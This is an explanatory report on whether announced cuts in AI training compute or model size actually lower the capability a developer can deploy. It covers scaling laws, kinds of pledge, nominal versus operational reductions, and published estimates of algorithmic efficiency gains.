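# Whether announced cuts in AI training compute or model size reduce the capability a developer can deploy

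## How training compute and model size relate to a deployed model

Companies train large AI models on specialised chips, and a model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that this total grew four- to fivefold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024. Models with more training compute have mostly been more capable. People who want to slow AI development, or to keep it within what humans can supervise, have therefore proposed capping the compute used in a training run, capping the size of a model, or halting new runs for a time.

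Whether an announced cut in training compute or model size achieves much depends on how far it reduces deployable capability, which is the best task performance a developer can offer users, or use internally, with its models, hardware and budget. Training compute and model size both affect deployable capability, but so does the work done between the first training run and the product.

### Operations, parameters and tokens

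Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

Model size is the number of parameters, or weights: the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training sets. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. For each token of training text, the chips perform about six operations per parameter. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) belong to the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The other four belong to the backward pass, where two carry the error back through the network and two work out the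 correction to the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb, usually written 6ND:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Language-model training usually runs at 20% to 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40%, a thousand H100s would finish the 70-billion-parameter run in about 17 days, and ten thousand would finish it in under two. Both clusters would use the same total FLOP, so a limit on that total doesn't restrict the size of the cluster a developer can use.

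Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network. The number of parameters active for each token is much smaller than the total, and only the active parameters count in the 6ND rule. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any token, takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 40 billion, though the machines that run it must still hold all 400 billion in memory. A developer making a pledge about "model size" therefore has to specify which count it means.

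### From experiments to serving

Before the final training run of a released model, a developer has already used a lot of compute. It trains small models to test which ideas work at larger scale, generates synthetic data (text written by other models), and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research and development (R&D) compute budget goes to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. MiniMax's figure depends on one uncertain estimate, for a model in its Hailuo video family, and falls to about 12% without that family. These are shares of spending. Measured in FLOP (computing operations), the final runs' shares are probably somewhat larger,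 because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, a cap that applies only to final runs does not restrict most of the R&D compute budget.

The developer then pretrains the model on its 1.4 trillion tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training process adjusts its parameters after each batch. This takes two to four months for leading models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to an analysis of leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

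Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that succeeded. The compute required varies widely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 used in pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, post-training would add about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at Llama's proportion and about 1.5 × 10^23 at R1's.

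Capability gains do not closely track the amount of compute used. Erben and colleagues examine one post-training step for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI. The step used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than the original training, and raised the average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

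The last stage is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, because serving needs only the forward pass. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Serving matches the compute used in pretraining after 4.2 trillion tokens, three times the length of the training text, and a popular product can go far beyond that. Developers can also use more inference compute on a single answer by letting the model reason at length before it replies, which often improves the answer without changing the parameters.

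Companies use the same stock of chips for all these stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's stock-market filing that at most 27% went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use.

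Pretraining, serving customers and testing ideas compete for the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips that do this work) at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run occupies its chips for months, and a company that gives it up can use those chips for something else.

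### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers measure the progress of pretraining by the loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts text that it did not see in training. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is an equation, which researchers fit to many training runs, for how loss falls as compute rises. In its simplest form it is a power law:

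loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants. Fuller versions add a term for the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The law applies when the developer scales parameters and data together in sensible proportion.

The exponent b is small, so loss falls smoothly but slowly as compute grows. If b were 0.05, for example, halving the compute would raise the loss by about 3.5%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Larger runs also generally have lower loss across developers, as shown in a plot of 231 language models reproduced by Erben and colleagues.

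So halving compute does not halve capability, but a rise of a few percent in loss can still mean a large drop in capability. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models on a fixed sample of the company's internal code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, then losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.8 correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 45% for the correct token. With the illustrative exponent above, training GPT-4 with half the compute would have left its loss near 0.94, about two-fifths of the way back to GPT-3.5.

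It is much harder to predict which abilities a cut would remove, because compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the GPT-3 series scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which scores jumped well above chance. Critics argue that all-or-nothing marking creates such jumps and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. According to the article, however, all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or not. For someone planning a cut, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because on either view the compute needed for a useful ability may be just above or just below the new limit.

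Loss also measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The inference is plausible, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which can shift the scores.

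### Kinds of announced reduction

Developers and outside proposers have put forward five kinds of cut, and these act on different parts of the process.

- A cap on one run limits the product 6ND for a single model. If the cap halves the 70-billion-parameter run, the developer can halve the training text, or it can shrink both numbers by about 30%, to 50 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. Its experiments and its serving go on as before.
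- A cap on model size limits parameters and leaves the training text alone. With 35 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens, the run is back at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer has simply trained a smaller model on more data.
- A delay moves the start of a run to a later date. The developer keeps its existing models in service, and unless the pledge covers research as well, it can keep experimenting.
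- A cancelled release comes after the developer has spent the training compute, and the model still exists inside the company. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites.
- A shift of compute to other uses changes how a company divides its chips and leaves the total alone. In an example from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, research aimed at greater capabilities drops from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Most of the remainder goes to safeguards and to other research, such as work on safety.

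The size of any of these cuts depends on the baseline, which is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If training runs grew in step with spending, a cap at this year's level would, a year later, be a cut of about three-quarters from the trend for Anthropic and two-thirds for OpenAI.

### Why compute attracts such pledges

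Datasets, algorithms and trained weights are harder to limit than computing power, because anyone who holds a copy can pass it on at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) stresses that chips are physical objects, which a supplier or a government can withhold. Large-scale training is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. A handful of firms dominate the main steps of chip production.

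The users are few as well. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 each of five leading developers had use of between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies, whose records of how much they use could help an outside checker. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, likewise lists measurability and concentration among the properties that make compute suitable for verification. The brief also notes that verification through compute could be tied to enforcement, and that the feature that allows this also makes compute contested, as some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

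A developer can calculate a run's training FLOP from its plans before training begins, but it can test capability only once there is a model. Compute may be the only quantity that lets a company make a checkable promise about a model before training it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists early measurement, along with compute's correlation with capability and risk, among the reasons compute appeals to regulators.

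How well that correlation holds is less settled. Erben and colleagues argue that reduced training compute fundamentally constrains what a model can do, and that developers cannot easily break this link under current methods. But they warn that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on long reasoning at inference. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress, and narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute, among the limits of governing AI through compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of a model, which is how the EU's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A filter only has to pick out most of the models worth examining, so it can work with a weaker correlation than a pledge to cut compute, which works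 only if capability falls along with the compute.

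## Nominal and operational reductions

A developer can keep a pledge to cut training compute and still release a model as capable as the one it would have released without the pledge. A nominal reduction is a cut in a declared quantity, such as training FLOP or parameters, whatever its effect on deployable capability. An operational reduction is a cut that leaves deployable capability lower at a stated date than it would have been without the cut. These are working definitions, not established terms in the field.

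Let K₁(t) be the developer's deployable capability at date t if it makes the cut, and K₀(t) its deployable capability at that date if it does not. The cut is operational at t when K₁(t) < K₀(t). The definition needs a date because a cut can have an effect in one month and none in another. If a developer halts a run in March and the model was due out in September, its users lose nothing in April.

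The gap can be measured by how much worse the developer's best system is on a given date, or by how much later the developer reaches a given level of capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses the second measure, defining "pacing" as intervening to delay when developers build AI of a given capability. A cut may also weaken a model at month-long software projects but leave it just as good at translation, so anyone who claims an operational reduction should name the tasks as well as the date.

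### Three baselines

Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 on some test today. The developer plans to reach 120 by next summer, and its main rival will probably reach 115. The developer then announces a cut in training compute or model size and reaches 110. It could truthfully call this progress over today's model, a sacrifice relative to its plan, or a loss of competitive position relative to its rival's expected score. Public statements about slowing down often leave it unclear which comparison is meant.

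Today's capability level is the easiest of these baselines to observe but the least useful for judging a cut, because capability is rising so fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At half that pace, Anthropic's models would still be improving about as fast as they were the year before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that in a slowdown progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

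A cut in training compute can reduce a model's capability even if the model is better than its predecessor. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 although its training run was probably smaller, but it might have been better still with more training compute.

The developer's own plan is closer to K₀, but the two can differ. A company may inflate a plan before cutting it, or may already have been about to abandon the plan for commercial reasons or because its chips were late. In either case, the pledge has little effect even though the announced cut is large.

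Comparing a developer with its rivals addresses a different question, which is who is ahead. If every developer makes the same cut, all of them may end up with weaker models but keep their relative positions. If only one does, its customers can switch to a competitor, so the cut can be operational for that company while the public still has access to the same capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had rivals in mind when he wrote in September 2026 that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

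A cut also affects how capable rivals' models will be. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models (training on their outputs) and using algorithms that Americans discovered. These estimates are rough, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a leader who slows down keeps its lead for longer than the current gap in months suggests.

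### The argument that a cut leaves capability intact

The case for expecting little from a compute or size limit has four premises:

1. The pledge limits one input to capability.
2. Capability also depends on other inputs, such as algorithms, data, post-training and inference compute.
3. The developer can raise those inputs within the pledge period.
4. It can do so at a bearable cost.

If all four hold, the developer makes up for the cut and deployable capability is what it would have been.

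How many inputs a pledge limits depends on its wording. A cap on the final training run limits only one. The AI Futures Project proposes a much broader rule, which would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Pretraining, experiments and running AI research assistants would share the remaining 5%, so a developer could not make up for a smaller training run by moving its chips to experiments. The group assumes that the published safety research would still help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute. The rule would not limit every input, including the ideas of human researchers, but it would prevent the easiest substitutions.

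There is good evidence that capability depends on more than pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, as a common yardstick for AI progress. But according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he concedes that chain-of-thought (step-by-step) reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering perplexity. A developer can therefore still improve its product a great deal without changing its pretrained model.

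Pachocki, however, holds that fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning bring out what pretraining has put into a model, and that progress in pretraining is the best guide to how AI is advancing, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI says models could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning only from about the level of GPT-4. So the later stages may improve a strong base model but be unable to replace one. Researchers could test this by holding a pretrained model fixed, increasing its post-training and reasoning time until its scores levelled off, and comparing the result with a larger pretrained model given the same treatment. If the fixed model levelled off well below the larger one, post-training and reasoning time would not be adequate substitutes for a larger pretrained model, and the argument would fail for the tasks tested.

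Suppose a developer halves a training run, and its methods then become twice as efficient. The half-sized run now yields what the full run would have yielded with the old methods, so the developer reaches the planned level late. If the methods would have improved anyway, the full-sized run would have benefited from them too, and the developer is still behind where it would have been. To close the gap with K₀, it needs improvements that it would not have made without the cut, such as those from moving the idle chips and researchers to work on algorithms.

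The premise about timing would fail if the pledge period were too short for new methods to reach a product, if suitable data had run out, or if the developer had already planned to use as much of the other inputs as it could. Some improvements also need a new training run before anyone can use them. Lifland warns that if developers delay training runs while software research continues, they build up a "software overhang", a store of unused improvements that could produce a sudden burst of progress once runs resume. Because those improvements don't add to deployable capability until then, an overhang makes a cut more effective during the pledge but less effective soon after it.

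The capability a developer can deploy depends on its hardware and budget. If the smaller model has to reason ten times as long to match the planned one, the same chips can produce only about a tenth as many answers. The developer might accept that for its own researchers and for a few customers with valuable problems, but not for a free chatbot. Records of price, speed and the number of users served with this longer reasoning would show whether the developer could sustain it. A company that can sell the compute it no longer uses for training can more easily pay for the longer reasoning.

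The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold in full, which is a demanding condition. But showing that one of them fails doesn't show that the cut is large. A developer that makes up for nine-tenths of the loss has still made a small operational reduction. For most pledges, the useful question is how much of the loss the developer makes up for, and how soon.

### Five cases

A developer that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its last model might plan to use 10^27 for the next, then cut the new run to 5 × 10^26. This is a nominal reduction of half from the plan, but the new run still uses two-thirds more compute than the last one.

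Under a power law, the effect of extra compute on capability can be estimated from the ratio of the new run's compute to the last run's. The planned run would have used 3.3 times as much compute as the last one, and the cut run uses 1.7 times as much. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, the planned run would have lowered the loss by about 5.8%, and the cut run lowers it by about 2.5%. The developer therefore gives up more than half of the improvement it had planned in pretraining but still gets a better base model than it has now. The reduction is operational unless the developer makes up the difference elsewhere, for which it could use the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that the pledge frees and does not otherwise restrict.

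A developer may cancel its largest model and ship a smaller one. If it cancels before training, the large model never exists, and the cut is operational to the extent that the smaller model is worse. If it cancels after training, as OpenAI did with its successor to GPT-6 Astra, users get less than the developer planned, but the company still has the weights. Deployable capability includes internal use, so the developer has given up no deployable capability unless it also stops using the model for its own research and for training other models.

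The developer may also have planned all along to sell the smaller model as a cheaper option alongside the large one. In that case, its release does not offset anything, because it would have happened anyway.

Delaying the start of a training run by six weeks does not affect the developer's products during those six weeks, because pretraining alone takes months. The effect begins on the date when the new model would have been released. If the whole schedule moves back, the effect lasts six weeks. If the developer keeps improving its methods while it waits, the later run may produce a better model and let the developer catch up sooner.

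Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in November 2026, and estimates of its effect differ widely. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that his group's model estimates a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei expects this to offset some of the delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

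Part of the disagreement is probably about which delay is being measured. Because research continues throughout, the next model can slip by weeks while abilities expected several models later slip by days. Lifland's figure is more relevant to whether the delay postpones dangerous systems, but it comes from a forecasting model and is only as reliable as that model's assumptions about software progress. Outsiders also cannot check the length of the delay, because, as Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The commentary accepts that the company postponed something, since it had also told investors of the delay and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

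If a developer halves the parameters and doubles the training text, training compute stays the same. The smaller model may predict text somewhat less well if the new balance of parameters and data is poor or the added text is low in quality. But it needs only half as many operations for each token it writes, so the developer can use the same chips to serve twice as many users or let the model reason for twice as long. The cut is operational only if that extra reasoning doesn't make up for the weaker base model, and on some tasks the smaller model could perform better. A pledge to halve parameters is therefore weak evidence of an operational reduction unless it also limits training and serving compute.

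**Withdrawing a served model and deleting its weights** doesn't reduce any model's training compute, which the developer has already used, but it may be a larger operational reduction than any of the other cases. If the deleted model was the developer's best, deployable capability falls at once to that of the next best. If a stronger model had already replaced it, the best performance on offer doesn't change.

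The deletion also has to be complete. Cloud companies may hold copies, and the developer may have kept intermediate versions from training or smaller models distilled from the deleted one. Even after a complete deletion, the developer can train an equivalent model, probably with less compute than the first time if its methods have improved. Withdrawing a model without deleting it is a much weaker reduction, because the developer can redeploy it at any time.

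### Existing models as a stock

Of these cases, only deleting a model takes away something the developer already has. A limit on new training slows or stops the addition of new models, but every existing model remains available to serve customers, help with the company's research and earn money.

The AI Futures Project suggests the strictest version of such a limit as a stopgap: companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers and leave any remainder idle. No company could then train a frontier model, so the reduction would soon be operational relative to developers' plans, but deployable capability need not fall below today's level. The group also expects human engineers to keep making inference more efficient, which would let the same chips serve more people or run longer reasoning. It warns that companies might generate training data early and store it for use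 when training resumes.

In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia similarly limited deployed nuclear warheads without limiting the number in storage. Each agreed to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but neither had to destroy the warheads it removed. *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), a U.S. Senate document, records that the United States planned to comply by taking warheads off missiles and out of bomber bases, and by retiring some missiles, launchers and bombers. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, told senators that the treaty would "allow you to have as many warheads as you want", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. The Association notes that two earlier agreements, START I and START II, were stricter about delivery vehicles and required their destruction.

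A model that a developer withholds but keeps is like a warhead in storage. A limit on new training is looser than the treaty in one respect, because it leaves existing models in service. A nominal limit can still accompany a deeper cut. In 2004 the American government announced that it would cut its whole stockpile, including stored warheads, nearly in half, which the treaty did not require, and it did so by 2007.

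The comparison fails because models are software. Putting a stored warhead back on a missile takes physical work, and each warhead can be in only one place. A developer can copy a model at almost no cost, so counting deployed copies would mean little, and destroying one copy achieves nothing while another survives. The developer can also fine-tune a withdrawn model or give it better tools, then return it to service more capable than before. But the chips that run the copies are physical and limited in number, so a cap on the compute used for serving would restrict existing models, which a cap on training does not.

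## Measuring effective compute

Researchers combine a run's training FLOP with the quality of the developer's methods and data in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor

Physical compute is the run's training FLOP. The efficiency factor is how many times as much compute a reference method, such as the training recipe of a well-documented older model, would need to reach the same capability as the developer's model. A model trained with the reference method therefore has a factor of 1.

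Suppose two developers each train a 70-billion-parameter model with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The first uses the reference method. The second filters its text more carefully and uses a better architecture, so the first developer would need four times the compute to match the second model. The first model's effective compute is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the second's is about 2.4 × 10^24. A cap on physical FLOP treats the two runs alike. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, the second model's loss would be almost 7% lower, close to the 8% gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures.

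Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a real example of such a pair. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The essay estimates an efficiency gain of two to five times a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's older models. Over five years that compounds to roughly 30 to 3,000 times, so even a favourable comparison gives only a loose estimate of the factor.

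The factor is hard to measure because it depends on what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by studying a capability that already existed. They re-implemented image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year. They warned that this may strongly understate progress. When a capability first appears, older methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and nobody can measure how much compute the new method saved.

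### Fitting loss over time

Most later work on language models starts from an estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For each model they needed the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text.

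They began with a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model counts in the equation as having more parameters and training tokens than it really has. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D.

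They tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested each on data they had held back. In their preferred version, better pretraining methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the 2.7 to 3.

Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues say that they never observed a gain of that size directly, and that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. They also attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement over the period to larger training runs and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

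The main statistical difficulty is that better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so the equation can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. The equation also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good on a given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's essay, whose author co-wrote the 2024 study, calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". It also gives a wider confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated with updated data.

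### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Benchmark scores reflect post-training better than loss does, but a benchmark is useful only for a short time: early models all score near zero, and a few years later the best models all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one long series, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They fitted this equation:

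score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The team converted capability to efficiency by assuming that a model's capability equals k × log(training FLOP) + b. Here k is the capability gained when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) and the method stays the same, and b represents the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable non-distilled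 models at each date. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

That figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The annual gain is 5 times with the first Llama family's value of k, 4 times with Llama 2's, and 20 times with Llama 3.1's. Statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 and 50 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also measured progress among the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not those models were the most capable, and got about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

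### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

A more direct approach is to choose a score and track how the minimum training compute needed to reach it falls over time. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict international limits on AI development. He used training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

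For each threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that threshold. The median rate was 16 times a year. An average that gave less weight to thresholds where he trusted the data less was 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate is about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

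Each line is based on few models, usually between two and eight. The slopes at individual thresholds ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. A week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less estimated compute. xAI had used a great deal of compute for the score Grok 3 got; as Scher says, nobody improved training methods tenfold in that week.

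Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the benchmark-linking study, objected that the result depended on two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought it significant that so few models could move the average so far. He agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 20-fold in a year, and Shah forecast about 13-fold. They disagreed more about how much this method can prove than about the likely rate.

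Scher also checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold saving per year. But the newer model generates many more tokens for each answer and costs more to run, so higher inference compute offsets part of the saving in training compute.

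### Removing innovations one at a time

None of these studies shows which improvements produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations by training small language models with and without particular changes to the architecture and training procedure. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

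Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects, because some of those effects overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations the team did not test, such as better data and mixtures of experts, raised the factor to only about 76 at small scale, far below the 22,000 that the 2024 study inferred.

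They then looked for improvements that matter more in larger runs. Their baseline was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The two loss curves have different slopes, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

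The curves imply a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers when extended to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data multiplied that gain by a further 3.7. Until 2022, many developers followed advice to put most extra compute into larger models, but a study of the Chinchilla model then showed that they should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. All other changes multiplied the gain by about 2.6. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose value grows with scale.

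This is the only one of the four studies that controlled what changed between models, but its largest number is an extrapolation. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The result for 2023 therefore depends on extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope would change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller. They did not test improvements in data, and they left out post-training.

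### Why the estimates run from about 3 to 60 times a year

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that published rates range from 3 to 60 times a year and argues that a compute threshold would have to keep falling to stay effective. Some of the spread is statistical noise, but the studies also measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Training stages covered | Improvement per year |
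|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | Pretraining | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Mostly pretraining | 6× (1–50×) |
| Scher, 2025 | Compute needed for a fixed index score | Pretraining and post-training | 16× median, 60× weighted |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Loss of small models, extrapolated | Pretraining | 2.1× |

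**Catch-up and frontier progress.** Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods would raise the best available capability if compute stayed the same. Catch-up is probably faster, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the capability is possible. It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires estimating how old methods would have performed at a scale nobody tried. The rate of 60 times a year is therefore evidence about how soon others can reproduce today's models with less compute, but much weaker evidence about how fast a leading developer could advance on a fixed compute budget.

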